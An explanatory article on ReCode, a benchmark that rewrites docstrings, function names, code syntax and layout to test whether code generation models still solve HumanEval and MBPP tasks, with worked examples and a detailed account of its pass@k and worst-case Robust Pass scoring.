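# Robustness benchmarks that rewrite prompts and partial code for code generation models

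## What does a robustness benchmark for code generation test?

A code generation model is a language model that writes programs from a plain-language description, often with a few lines of code to start from. Researchers grade these models on benchmarks, where each task comes with unit tests that run the finished program on chosen inputs and compare what it returns with the right answer. A robustness benchmark keeps the tasks and tests but rewrites the prompt, the text that the model receives. It may reword the description, rename a function or change the layout of the code, but it should leave the task itself unchanged. The benchmark then counts how many tasks the model still solves.

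The best-known example is *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), built by a team mostly at Amazon. It started from users' anecdotal reports that an extra space in a line or a slightly different function name could lead a model to write completely different code. One earlier study had looked at the problem briefly, but no comprehensive benchmark measured how often such edits turned a right answer into a wrong one.

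### The parts of a task

ReCode takes its tasks from two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released HumanEval along with Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval has 164 tasks, all in Python. Task 58, with one of its two examples left out, looks like this:

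```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists.
    >>> common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])
    [2, 3]
    """
```

The line that begins with `def` is the function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs. The text between the triple quotation marks is the docstring, a plain-language description that programmers write inside the code, here with a worked example. The prompt ends there, and the model must write the rest without seeing the human-written reference solution or the unit tests. One of the tests calls the function on [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and the function must return [2, 3, 4]. OpenAI's grading program, *human eval*, records each attempt as passed, failed or timed out.

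Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand because their models had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. That precaution has become less effective over time. Caballar and Stryker's *What is HumanEval?* (2026) lists possible exposure during training among the benchmark's limits, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) gives examples of near-copies of MBPP tasks in a training corpus.

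*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021), from Google Research, introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 short tasks, each with a description (usually one sentence), a solution and three tests. The original prompt includes the three tests that the model's code must pass. ReCode puts the tasks in the same format as HumanEval, with a signature and a docstring that contains examples.

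Some of the crowdworkers' descriptions were vague. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying more. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 tasks, and on 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the share solved rose from 63% to 79%. This is an early hint of how much a task's wording matters, but the editing also fixed odd function signatures and tests that did not match the description, so wording may not explain the whole gain.

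### Counting passes

Language models usually pick each next token (a word or a piece of one) at random, weighted by probability. The same prompt can therefore yield a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The usual score for code models, pass@k, allows for this. It is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes a task's unit tests, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n solutions for each task, where n is at least k (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

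$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that k solutions, drawn from the n without replacement, are all wrong. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a task and two are correct. Pass@1 is then 0.2. There are 252 ways to draw five of the ten solutions, and 56 of those draws contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67, is biased.

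The success rate depends a lot on k, the number of attempts allowed per task. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A programmer who takes the first suggestion gets something like the lower rate.

When a model samples its output at random, it may pass on the original prompt and fail on the rewritten one because of an unlucky draw. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same output. The model then writes one solution per prompt, and pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main comparison of models to avoid this randomness.

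### Wrong code that passes

A pass rate depends on the tests used, and HumanEval's tests cover few cases. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a program that ChatGPT wrote for the `common` task above. The program finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set, a Python structure that keeps no order. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of the wrong programs that models write, gives a shorter incorrect program for the same task, which intersects the two lists as sets and never sorts the result.

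ChatGPT's program passed every original test. The standard Python interpreter lists a small set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so an answer like 2, 3, 4 happens to come out sorted. Liu and colleagues added a test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, and the program failed.

Their tool, EvalPlus, produces such inputs in bulk. It gives ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing tests and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per task. It then alters these automatically by type, for instance by adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list, to generate about a thousand more. Running the reference solution gives the expected answer for each input. Because this requires correct reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and found defects in 18 of the originals. One of these, a date validity check, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.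 For 83 tasks they also specified which inputs are valid, so that a program does not fail for mishandling an input the task never covered.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the same prompts but has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6 by the same count. Under greedy decoding, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The pass rate of Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1%, which put it ahead of ChatGPT.

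Thin tests can make a model look more or less robust than it is. A reworded prompt may lead the model to write a subtly wrong program that passes anyway, so the benchmark misses the failure. Or the program for the original prompt may have been wrong but passed by luck, while the reworded prompt produces a different wrong program that fails. The benchmark then records a loss of robustness on a task the model never solved. ReCode appeared before EvalPlus and uses the original benchmarks, so its published figures may contain both errors.

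### Same tests, new prompt

A researcher first runs the model on the original prompts and records the pass rate, which robustness papers call the nominal pass rate. A program then changes the prompts. Each change is usually called a perturbation, and each rewritten prompt is a variant. The model answers the variants, and the same tests grade the answers, calling the function by its new name if the rewriting has renamed it. ReCode has more than 30 kinds of perturbation, which change docstrings, names, code syntax and layout, and gives credit on a task only if the model solves every variant in a group.

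Wang and colleagues give two examples of failures. InCoder-6B, an open code model, correctly wrote a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list differ. They then translated the docstring into another language and back, which produced a smoother sentence with the same meaning. Given this version, the model reversed the test, so its function returned true when the list contained repeats. The docstring still contained worked examples that contradicted this answer. In the other case, CodeGen-16B-mono, another open model, had to remove the lowercase letters from a string. It did so when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but when the name was `removeLowercase`, it wrote code that converted the whole string to lowercase.

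Code suits robustness experiments because a computer can grade it by running it against tests. Most earlier work on the robustness of language models dealt with classification, where the output is a label that either stays correct or does not. Prose is harder to grade because if a model answers two phrasings of a question with two different essays, somebody has to judge whether the second is worse, and judgements differ.

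Robustness here means that the model's answer stays correct when the prompt is reworded, even if the program changes. The model might use a loop where it had used a built-in function, for example, and still pass the tests. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution would be a poor substitute for running tests. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's solutions by BLEU, a measure of similarity in wording, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

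Running the code shows whether it solves the original task, but not whether the rewritten prompt still describes that task. If the rewrite has changed the request, a model that follows the new wording will fail the original tests, and the benchmark will count this as the model's error. Much of the work in building these benchmarks, and much of the debate about them, is about whether the rewritten prompts still ask for the same thing.

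### Natural changes and adversarial search

ReCode draws changes at random, without using the model's responses, from kinds that programmers plausibly make, such as common typos in a docstring or a tab in place of four spaces. An adversarial search instead tries a change, observes how the model responds, keeps the change if it pushes the model towards a mistake, and repeats until it finds an input that causes one.

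The search method depends on what the attacker can see. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) describes attacks that need access to the model's parameters. They choose new variable names by following the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. ALERT, another attack, uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the most damaging and recombines them. ALERT's developers stressed naturalness, meaning how likely a programmer would be to write the altered code. GraphCodeAttack, the 2023 paper's own attack, makes more complex changes with less emphasis on naturalness.

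Wang and colleagues chose random changes because adversarial searches are hard to keep within the bounds of what people would really write and often take more computation. They left adversarial search for future work. Random changes also let a benchmark test every model on the same rewritten prompts, whereas an attack tuned to one model may not affect another.

A ReCode score estimates how well a model copes with ordinary variation in how people write. A model with a good score may still fail on inputs found by searching for failures. Conversely, an attack that succeeds with variable names no programmer would choose is weak evidence about everyday use.

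### Where the method came from

Software testers had a form of this idea, called metamorphic testing, before language models wrote code. It deals with the oracle problem, which is that a program's correct output can be hard to know in advance. The tester checks a relation between two outputs. For example, sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal, so a program that returns different values for them has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. For a model that reads code, the tester might replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop and check that the model's prediction stays the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers that do this, under names such as counterfactual examples, adversarial attacks and obfuscation. All 45 tested robustness, and the review recommends extending the method to code generation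 and to datasets such as HumanEval and MBPP. Benchmarks like ReCode borrow the meaning-preserving change but have less need to compare outputs with each other, because their unit tests already check whether the code is correct. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) applies the approach to formal statements about how a circuit must behave, and counts the changes from correct to wrong separately from overall accuracy.

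Adversarial examples came from research on images, where tiny changes to a picture could make a model misclassify it. Research on language followed, where swapping in synonyms could fool some models. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) extended the idea to code. Noise is harder to add to code than to a picture, because pixel values can shift by any small amount, while one wrong character may stop a program from running.

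The nearest forerunner of ReCode in code generation is a short passage in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. The AlphaCode team altered problem descriptions and tested a one-billion-parameter version of the model on them. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem and submitted ten, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct. The model solved 13.5% of problems with the original descriptions, 12.5% with seven synonym substitutions, 12.1% with up to six variables consistently renamed, and 11.3% with thirty typos. Deleting each word with a probability of 0.4 halved the solve rate to 6.7%, but this also removes information needed to solve the problem. The team concluded that the model largely ignored changes that did not matter and responded to those that did. They also found that better models'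 solve rates fell by a larger proportion when the descriptions got worse.

Wang and colleagues thought this check was too narrow because it used few kinds of change and allowed more attempts than any programmer would make. The number of attempts is the more serious problem. A rewording that makes correct programs much rarer can still leave one or two among 1,024, so the solve rate may hardly change even though a user who asks once is much less likely to get a correct program. ReCode's main comparison gives the model one attempt at each prompt.

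## How does ReCode rewrite a prompt?

ReCode includes both a dataset and scripts. Wang and colleagues divide the work among three commands. The first generates the perturbed prompts, the second runs a model on them and on the originals, and the third computes the scores. The first command makes four families of changes, which affect the docstring, the function name, the syntax of partial code, and the layout of that code.

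ReCode makes one kind of change at a time. A variant with typos in its docstring keeps its original function name and layout, so if a model fails, a researcher can tell which change caused the failure. When a change involves chance, such as which letters get a typo, ReCode writes five versions of each prompt, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices). It writes only one version when a change always gives the same text. Wang and colleagues published the finished variants of HumanEval and MBPP, and ReCode's scripts also accept other datasets.

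The MBPP task `remove_Occ` can illustrate all four families. Its signature is `def remove_Occ(s, ch):`, where `s` is a string and `ch` is a single character. The docstring begins with "Write a python function" and asks for code to "remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string". Three worked examples follow, the first showing that `remove_Occ("hello","l")` returns `"heo"`.

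Wang and colleagues show syntax and layout variants of `remove_Occ`, but they illustrate docstring and name changes on a different task, `find_char_long`. The docstring and name variants of `remove_Occ` below are therefore written by hand, following the published rules. The real scripts make random choices, so their output would differ.

### Docstrings

The docstring changes come from *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), a library of 117 text transformations. Researchers contributed the transformations as short Python programs, each of which alters a sentence. Dhole and colleagues asked for something close to what linguists call a quasi-paraphrase rather than strict equivalence, and they also accepted noise, human mistakes and differences of style. Some of the programs change the meaning on purpose, for example by swapping in antonyms or removing a negation. Each program is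 tagged for whether it preserves meaning, but Dhole and colleagues note that these hand-assigned tags depend on the annotator's interpretation.

A loose standard for preserving meaning does little harm when the task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, one of the tasks Dhole and colleagues tried. It matters more for code prompts, where changing a single word can change which program is correct. A larger drop in a model's score also doesn't mean that a rewrite changed the meaning more. In their tests on text classifiers, 22 transformations tagged as highly meaning-preserving lowered scores more on average than 20 tagged as possibly changing the meaning.

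Wang and colleagues picked ten transformations that they judged likely to keep the meaning. The table shows them applied to part of the `remove_Occ` description, "remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string".

| Change | What it does | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTranslation | Translates the text into German and back | 1, deterministic | remove the first and last occurrence of a particular character from the string |
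| ButterFingers | Replaces a character with a similar one, chance 0.05 per character | 5, random | remove first and lasr occurrence of a giben character from the string |
| ChangeCharCase | Turns a character into a capital, chance 0.35 | 5, random | reMovE first aNd lAst ocCurrence of a giVen chaRacter from the StRing |
| EnglishInflectionalVariation | Changes the form of randomly chosen words, such as singular to plural | 5, random | remove first and last occurrences of a given characters from the string |
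| SwapCharacters | Swaps two neighbouring characters, chance 0.05 | 5, random | remove frist and last occurrence of a given charcater from the string |
| SynonymInsertion | Adds a synonym next to a word, chance 0.35 | 5, random | remove take first and last occurrence happening of a given character from the string |
| SynonymSubstitution | Replaces a word with a synonym, chance 0.35 | 5, random | withdraw first and last happening of a given character from the string |
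| TenseTransformationPast | Puts sentences into the past tense | 1, deterministic | probably unchanged |
| TenseTransformationFuture | Puts sentences into the future tense | 1, deterministic | probably unchanged |
| Whitespace | Adds a space (chance 0.1) or removes one (0.05) | 5, random | remove firs t and lastoccurrence of a given character from the string |

The probabilities differ because the changes damage a sentence at different rates. The `remove_Occ` description has 80 letters, so a probability of 0.05 per letter gives about four typos. Wang and colleagues kept the probability low to keep the text plausible. ButterFingers imitates hitting the wrong key. In the printed variant of `find_char_long`, it changes instances of t to h, r and y, which are near t on a keyboard.

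Synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The chance of attempting a change is much higher here, at 0.35, partly because many attempts change nothing. SynonymInsertion skips punctuation and common function words, and both synonym changes skip words that belong to the code. The replacements can be odd. In the printed variant of the `find_char_long` task, which asks for the words in a string that have at least four characters, "string" has become "chain" and "are" has become "equal". WordNet is a general dictionary, and the script evidently doesn't detect that "string" here means a piece of text.

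The two tense changes barely alter some prompts. In `find_char_long`, they turn "are" into "was" or "will be" and leave the opening "Write" alone. The `remove_Occ` description has no verb like "are", so both changes may well return it unchanged.

ReCode takes the sentences out of the docstring, changes them and puts them back. In the variants that Wang and colleagues show, the worked examples stay intact, so a model that cannot interpret a garbled sentence can still use the examples.

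### Words that must not change

NL-Augmenter's programs are designed for ordinary prose, but a docstring often refers to parts of the program by name. Wang and colleagues give the example "Create a list a[][]", which a careless transformation can turn into "Create a list [a][]". A person would be unlikely to make that typo, and it could make the request unclear.

To prevent this, ReCode runs tree-sitter, a parser that breaks source code into labelled parts, over the prompt and the reference solution together. It collects the names of functions, variables and types, and leaves those words unchanged when it alters the docstring. ReCode uses the solution only to build this list and does not show it to the model at this stage.

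For `remove_Occ`, the protected names include `s`, `ch` and `i`. None of these is a word in the description, so any word in the sentence can change. The protection is easier to see in the HumanEval task `truncate_number`, which has a parameter named `number`. Its printed ButterFingers variant misspells "smaller", "return" and "part" but leaves "number" unchanged.

ReCode protects only words that the code uses as names. In `find_char_long`, it does not protect "string", which programmers would read as a technical term, or "regex", which becomes "reGex" in one variant.

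### Function names

The second family renames the function that the model has to complete. One change, CamelCase, is deterministic and switches the name between snake case, which joins words with underscores, and camel case, which marks each new word with a capital letter. The other five are random and reuse operations from the docstring list, with the same probabilities where they have them.

| Change | `remove_Occ` could become | `find_char_long` in the paper |
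|---|---|---|
| CamelCase | `removeOcc` | `findCharLong` |
| ButterFingers | `remoce_Occ` | `finf_char_long` |
| SwapCharacters | `rmeove_Occ` | `find_cahr_long` |
| ChangeCharCase | `reMovE_Occ` | `finD_chaR_long` |
| InflectionalVariation | `removed_Occ` | `found_chars_long` |
| SynonymSubstitution | `withdraw_Occ` | `discover_char_long` |

A function's name usually appears several times in a prompt, because the worked examples call it. ReCode changes every mention. Under CamelCase the start of the task and its first example become:

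```python
def removeOcc(s, ch):
    ...
    >>> removeOcc("hello","l")
    "heo"
```

Without this step, the prompt would define one function and demonstrate another. The unit tests also need the right name. In a copy of the perturbed HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, each record has a field for the function that the tests call. Other fields hold the seed and the name of the perturbation, so a researcher can trace any failure to the exact variant.

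The model writes only the body of the function, so it has to reproduce a misspelled name only if the function calls itself. The name matters mainly as a clue to what the function should do. `remove_Occ` is already a poor clue, since a reader has to guess that "Occ" stands for "occurrence".

### Adding half of the solution

ReCode can change docstrings and names in the ordinary prompt, which stops after the docstring, but it needs some code to change syntax and layout. Wang and colleagues therefore made a second version of each benchmark, in which the prompt also contains the first half of the reference solution. This version is meant to simulate a programmer asking for a completion partway through writing a function, when the code is still likely to change.

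If the solution has *k* lines, ReCode adds the first ⌊*k*/2⌋, which means half, rounded down. The prompt for `remove_Occ` gains four lines, so the full solution must have eight or nine. The first line, `for i in range(len(s)):`, starts a loop over the positions in the string. The other three lines sit inside the loop:

```python
        if s[i] == ch:
            s = s[0:i] + s[i + 1:]
            break
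```

This loop removes the first occurrence of the character and stops. The model still has to remove the last occurrence and return the result. A one-line solution contributes nothing, because half of one rounds down to zero.

Including half of the solution in the prompt makes a task much easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model in the original comparison, solved 30.5% of HumanEval tasks from the ordinary prompt and 54.9% when the prompt included partial code. On MBPP, the figures were 40.7% and 57.1%. The partial-code tasks therefore need their own nominal pass rate, measured before the code is rewritten. Using 30.5% as the baseline would make most of the syntax changes appear to help the model. With operands swapped, for example, it still solved 51.2% of HumanEval, which is a small drop from 54.9% but would look like a large gain over 30.5%.

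ReCode also keeps the same block of code before and after each rewrite, so that a variant reveals no more of the solution than the original prompt.

### Changes to code syntax

The syntax changes rewrite the partial code into a form that should behave identically. They take more care than adding a typo, because a script can misspell a word without looking at anything else, but a new variable name has to replace the old one everywhere. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later project from the same Amazon laboratory on training more robust models, uses this difference to sort perturbations into context-free and context-sensitive ones.

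Wang and colleagues adapted three of the six transformations from the software for *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a way of training code models by "naturalizing" source code. All three involve a random choice.

DeadCodeInserter adds a block that can never run, either a loop with zero iterations or a condition that is always false, at a random point. It fills the block with a statement copied from nearby. The `remove_Occ` variant in the paper begins:

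```python
    if False:
        break
    for i in range(len(s)):
```

The copied `break` makes this a doubtful example, since Python allows `break` only inside a loop. ReCode added a different kind of block to a HumanEval task that converts numbers between bases: a loop over `range(0)` containing a copy of the line `return ret`. Python skips that loop, but the prompt now has a return statement in the middle of an unfinished calculation.

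OperandSwap picks a comparison or similar operation and swaps its two sides, changing the operator if necessary, so `a<b` becomes `b>a`. In `remove_Occ`, `s[i] == ch` becomes `ch == s[i]`, and the operator stays the same because equality is symmetric.

For-While Switch turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, or the reverse. For `remove_Occ` the lines inside the loop stay as they were, and the code around them becomes:

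```python
    i = 0
    while i < len(s):
        # same three lines as before
        i = i + 1
```

A `for` loop moves through the positions automatically. The `while` version has to set the counter to zero and increase it explicitly, so the rewrite adds two lines.

The other three syntax changes rename a variable. Each picks the variable that occurs most often in the partial code, which in `remove_Occ` is `s`, with five uses against four for `i`. They differ in where the new name comes from:

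```python
    if lines[i] == ch:     # VarRenamerCB
    if VAR_0[i] == ch:     # VarRenamerNaive
    if z5[i] == ch:        # VarRenamerRN
```

VarRenamerCB chooses a variable's new name using CodeBERT, a smaller model trained on code and text. ReCode replaces every use of the variable with a mask, and CodeBERT predicts candidate names for each mask, with a probability for each candidate. ReCode adds up each candidate's probabilities over all the masks and uses the candidate with the highest total. VarRenamerNaive always uses `VAR_0`, as in the NatGen software, and VarRenamerRN generates a random string that is half letters and half digits.

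Wang and colleagues expect CodeBERT's names to be the most natural, and `lines` does look like a name a programmer would write. It is also slightly misleading, because the function takes one string, not a list of lines. `VAR_0` is ugly but gives no false hint about what the variable holds.

The new name replaces the old one throughout the prompt. `s` is a parameter, so the signature changes to `def remove_Occ(lines, ch):`. The worked examples pass arguments by position, so they stay the same.

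### Changes to layout

The last family changes the code's layout but not what it does. Three of the six changes only add blank lines. NewlineAfterDoc puts one between the docstring and the partial code, and NewlineAfterCode puts one at the end of the prompt. NewlineRandom, the only random change in the family, inserts them at random positions.

Python ignores blank lines, but programmers use them to separate blocks of code. In `remove_Occ`, NewlineAfterCode adds a blank line directly after `break`, where the model starts to write. This may suggest to a model that the loop is finished. The loop is finished in this task, but in others the partial code ends halfway through a block.

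Tab-Indent replaces the spaces at the start of each line with tabs, or replaces tabs with four spaces. Python uses indentation to mark blocks, and the interpreter generally rejects a block that mixes tabs and spaces. The model therefore has to continue with the indentation used in the rewritten prompt. Code that would have been correct under the original prompt can fail just because its indentation doesn't match.

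Line Split takes the longest line of the partial code and breaks it in the middle. In `remove_Occ` that is the line that rebuilds the string, which could become:

```python
            s = s[0:i] + \
                s[i + 1:]
```

The backslash tells Python that the statement continues on the next line.

Doc2Comments moves the description out of the triple quotation marks and into comments, which in Python start with a hash sign. The first line of the `remove_Occ` description becomes `# Write a python function to remove`. The worked examples also become comments, and the first one starts with `# >>> remove_Occ("hello","l")`.

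The wording is the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that switches between Java's two comment styles, but their published benchmark tests only Python.

### Counting the variants

ReCode produces five variants of a prompt for each random change and one for each deterministic change, so the number of variants in each family can be calculated from the list of changes.

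| Family | Changes | Random | Deterministic | Variants per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 × 5 + 3 = 38 |
| Function name | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 × 5 + 1 = 26 |
| Code syntax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 × 5 + 2 = 22 |
| Layout | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 × 5 + 5 = 10 |
| All | 28 | 17 | 11 | 96 |

For HumanEval's 164 tasks this comes to 15,744 rewritten prompts, each of which the model has to answer.

Two entries in the table are a matter of judgement. The appendix to the ReCode paper doesn't specify whether VarRenamerCB is random, but the table lists it as deterministic because it always picks the highest-scoring name. The main text describes Tab-Indent as random, while the appendix describes it as deterministic, and the table follows the appendix. If both transformations were random, the total would be 104.

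ReCode's rewrites of a prompt are often not all different. The partial code of `remove_Occ` has one loop and one comparison, so For-While Switch and OperandSwap can each change only one place and give the same result with all five seeds. That leaves at most 14 distinct syntax variants out of 22. Short function names can also produce duplicates. `remove_Occ` has nine letters, and if each has a 0.05 chance of a typo, the name has no typo about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). On average, about two of its five ButterFingers versions would then contain a typo, unless the script has an extra step that forces one.

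These duplicates also make scores hard to compare across families, because a model gets credit only if it solves every variant in a family. A docstring score depends on up to 38 attempts, and a layout score on about 10.

ReCode is usually described as having over 30 transformations, as in Wang and colleagues' abstract, but the paper's appendix describes 28, and the detailed results cover the same 28. Five of these, including ButterFingers and SynonymSubstitution, appear in both the docstring and function-name lists, so there are 23 distinct operations.

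## How is a worst-case pass rate computed, and what can lower it?

Wang and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model solves every variant of it. A model that solves a docstring's original wording and 36 of its 38 rewordings therefore fails the task. Their score, Robust Pass, is the share of tasks on which a user would get a correct program whichever tested wording they used. It is usually much lower than the chance that a single reworded prompt works, and some of the difference can arise without any rewording.

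### One attempt at each prompt

Under greedy decoding the model writes one program per prompt, so every prompt simply passes or fails. With N tasks and s variants of each, Robust Pass (RP) is

$$\text{RP}_s@1 = \frac{\text{number of tasks with all } s \text{ variants solved}}{N}$$

Robust Drop (RD) expresses the fall from the nominal pass rate as a share of that rate:

$$\text{RD}_s@1 = \frac{\text{pass@}1 - \text{RP}_s@1}{\text{pass@}1}$$

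Robust Relative (RR) counts tasks whose outcome changes in either direction:

$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N}$$

RC⁻ is the number of losses, meaning tasks that the model solves from the original prompt but fails on at least one variant. RC⁺ is the number of gains, meaning tasks that it fails from the original prompt but solves on at least one variant. Wang and colleagues say a gain is "arguably" a sign of poor robustness too, because the model's success still depended on the wording.

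CodeGen-16B-mono's published nominal pass rate of 30.5% means it solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 tasks from the original prompts. Its RP of 12.8% means it solved 21 tasks under every docstring variant. Its RD is 58%, because the drop of 29 tasks is 58% of the original 50. Its RR of 35.4% means the outcome changed on 58 tasks.

The published scores limit how those 58 tasks divide into losses and gains, but do not give the exact split. Suppose the model failed b of the 21 fully solved tasks from the original prompt. The other 21 − b are among the 50 it solved from that prompt, so it lost 50 − (21 − b) = 29 + b tasks and gained 29 − b. The split is probably close to even, because a model will rarely solve all 38 rewordings of a prompt after failing the prompt itself. The b tasks are themselves gains, so b is at most 14 and the model gained between 15 and 29 tasks. It therefore solved between 65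 and 79 tasks from at least one wording of the docstring, and 21 from all 38 rewordings.

If a change produces only one variant, RR can be split exactly into tasks gained and tasks lost. When ReCode put the docstrings into the past tense, CodeGen-16B-mono again solved 50 tasks, so RD was zero even though RR was 7.3%, or 12 tasks. Six tasks went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In the future tense, the model solved 51 tasks, gaining six and losing five, and RD was −2%.

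RD and RR also depend on how many tasks a model solves from the original prompts. InCoder-1B, a much weaker model than CodeGen, solved 17 tasks from those prompts and four under every docstring variant. Its RD of 76% is worse than CodeGen's 58%, although its count fell by only 13 tasks and CodeGen's by 29. Its RR of 14.6% looks far better than CodeGen's 35.4%, but a model that fails most tasks under every wording has few outcomes that can change. Wang and colleagues advise reporting all three scores for this reason.

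### Several attempts at each prompt

The definitions extend to a model that samples its output at random. The researcher generates n programs for every variant and numbers them. The first program for each variant belongs to round one, the second to round two, and so on. A round succeeds if the programs for all s variants are correct. If rc is the number of successful rounds for a task, then

$$\text{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-rc}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

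This is the pass@k formula with successful rounds in place of correct programs. Suppose a task has two variants and the model writes five programs for each. The programs for one variant are correct in rounds 1 to 4, and those for the other in rounds 2 to 5. Both variants pass only in rounds 2, 3 and 4, so RP@1 is 0.6, although the model solved each variant four times out of five. RP@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. For any k, every variant must succeed in the same round, which is stricter than requiring each variant to succeed at least once in k attempts.

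The programs are numbered arbitrarily, but the numbering affects the result. If both variants had failed in the same round, four of the five rounds would have succeeded and RP@1 would have been 0.8. Averaged over all orderings, RP@1 is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

RR extends in the same way, with rc⁻ and rc⁺ as the numbers of rounds that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

$$\text{RR}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[2 - \frac{\binom{n-rc^{[-]}}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} - \frac{\binom{n-rc^{[+]}}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

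With n = k = 1 the expression reduces to the simple count of changed tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested the sampled scores with 100 programs per prompt and one variant per task. As k grew, RD stayed about the same because the nominal pass rate and RP rose together. RR increased because more attempts per task gave more chances for an outcome to change. RR figures reported at different values of k are therefore hard to compare, though RD figures may still be comparable. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of programs generated made no significant difference to the three scores at k = 1. That test also used one variant per task, so it did not involve choosing the worst case from several variants.

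### Why more variants lower the score

For its headline results, ReCode applies the worst-case rule to whole families, and each additional variant in a family is another opportunity to fail.

If a model solved each variant of a task independently with probability 0.9, it would solve all five versions of one random change 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and all 38 docstring variants about 2% of the time (0.9³⁸). The table applies the same simplified calculation to each family.

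| Group of variants | Variants per task | All solved if each has a 0.9 chance | All solved if each has a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random change | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| Layout | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| Code syntax | 22 | 10% | 80% |
| Function name | 26 | 6% | 77% |
| Docstring | 38 | 2% | 68% |

The model in this calculation is equally good at every kind of variant, yet its layout score is many times its docstring score. Scores for families with different numbers of variants are therefore not directly comparable.

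In practice the effect is smaller, because outcomes on the variants of a task tend to be correlated. A model that can easily write a function will usually write it from any wording. With CodeGen-16B-mono, the most damaging docstring changes (random capitals and stray spaces) each left 29 of the original 50 tasks solved under all five versions, and 21 tasks remained across all ten changes. Multiplying the ten changes' survival rates suggests that only two or three tasks would have remained if the failures from each change had been independent.

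The number of variants alone also does not determine how the families rank. CodeGen-16B-mono's RD was 71% for the syntax family, which has 22 variants, and 58% for the docstring family, which has 38. Its RD for layout was 36%, but layout has ten variants, and it is unclear from that figure alone how much of the apparently smaller effect comes from having fewer variants. It would be fairer to compare single changes that have five versions each, or to draw the same number of variants at random from each family. Duplicates among ReCode's variants complicate even these comparisons.

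Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of random seeds by running CodeGen-16B-mono with greedy decoding on one to ten versions of each random change. RD and RR rose with the number of versions and then began to level off. They rose most for the docstring and syntax families, where the random choices have the widest range. The rise follows from the definitions, because an additional variant can turn a solved task into a failed one but never the reverse. The levelling-off suggests that ten versions would find few failures that five had missed. Since computation grows in proportion to the number of versions, Wang and colleagues chose five. A score computed with ten seeds should not be compared with one computed with five, and neither score measures the worst case over everything a programmer might write.

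### Failures without any rewording

If a model samples its answers, sending it the same prompt several times and keeping the worst result can also lower the pass rate. The drop looks like a lack of robustness, even though the prompt never changed.

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests models on building, editing and repairing web pages, with a judge model scoring the results against a checklist. For each task, the researchers took four independent answers to the same prompt and recorded the lowest score. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 66.96 for a single answer and 53.56 for the worst of four, a fall of 20%. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct fell from 39.95 to 27.78, or 30%. These are graded scores, not pass rates on unit tests, and some of the spread may come from the judge. Still, a ReCode-style formula would give an RD of 20% or 30% here, even though no prompt was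 changed.

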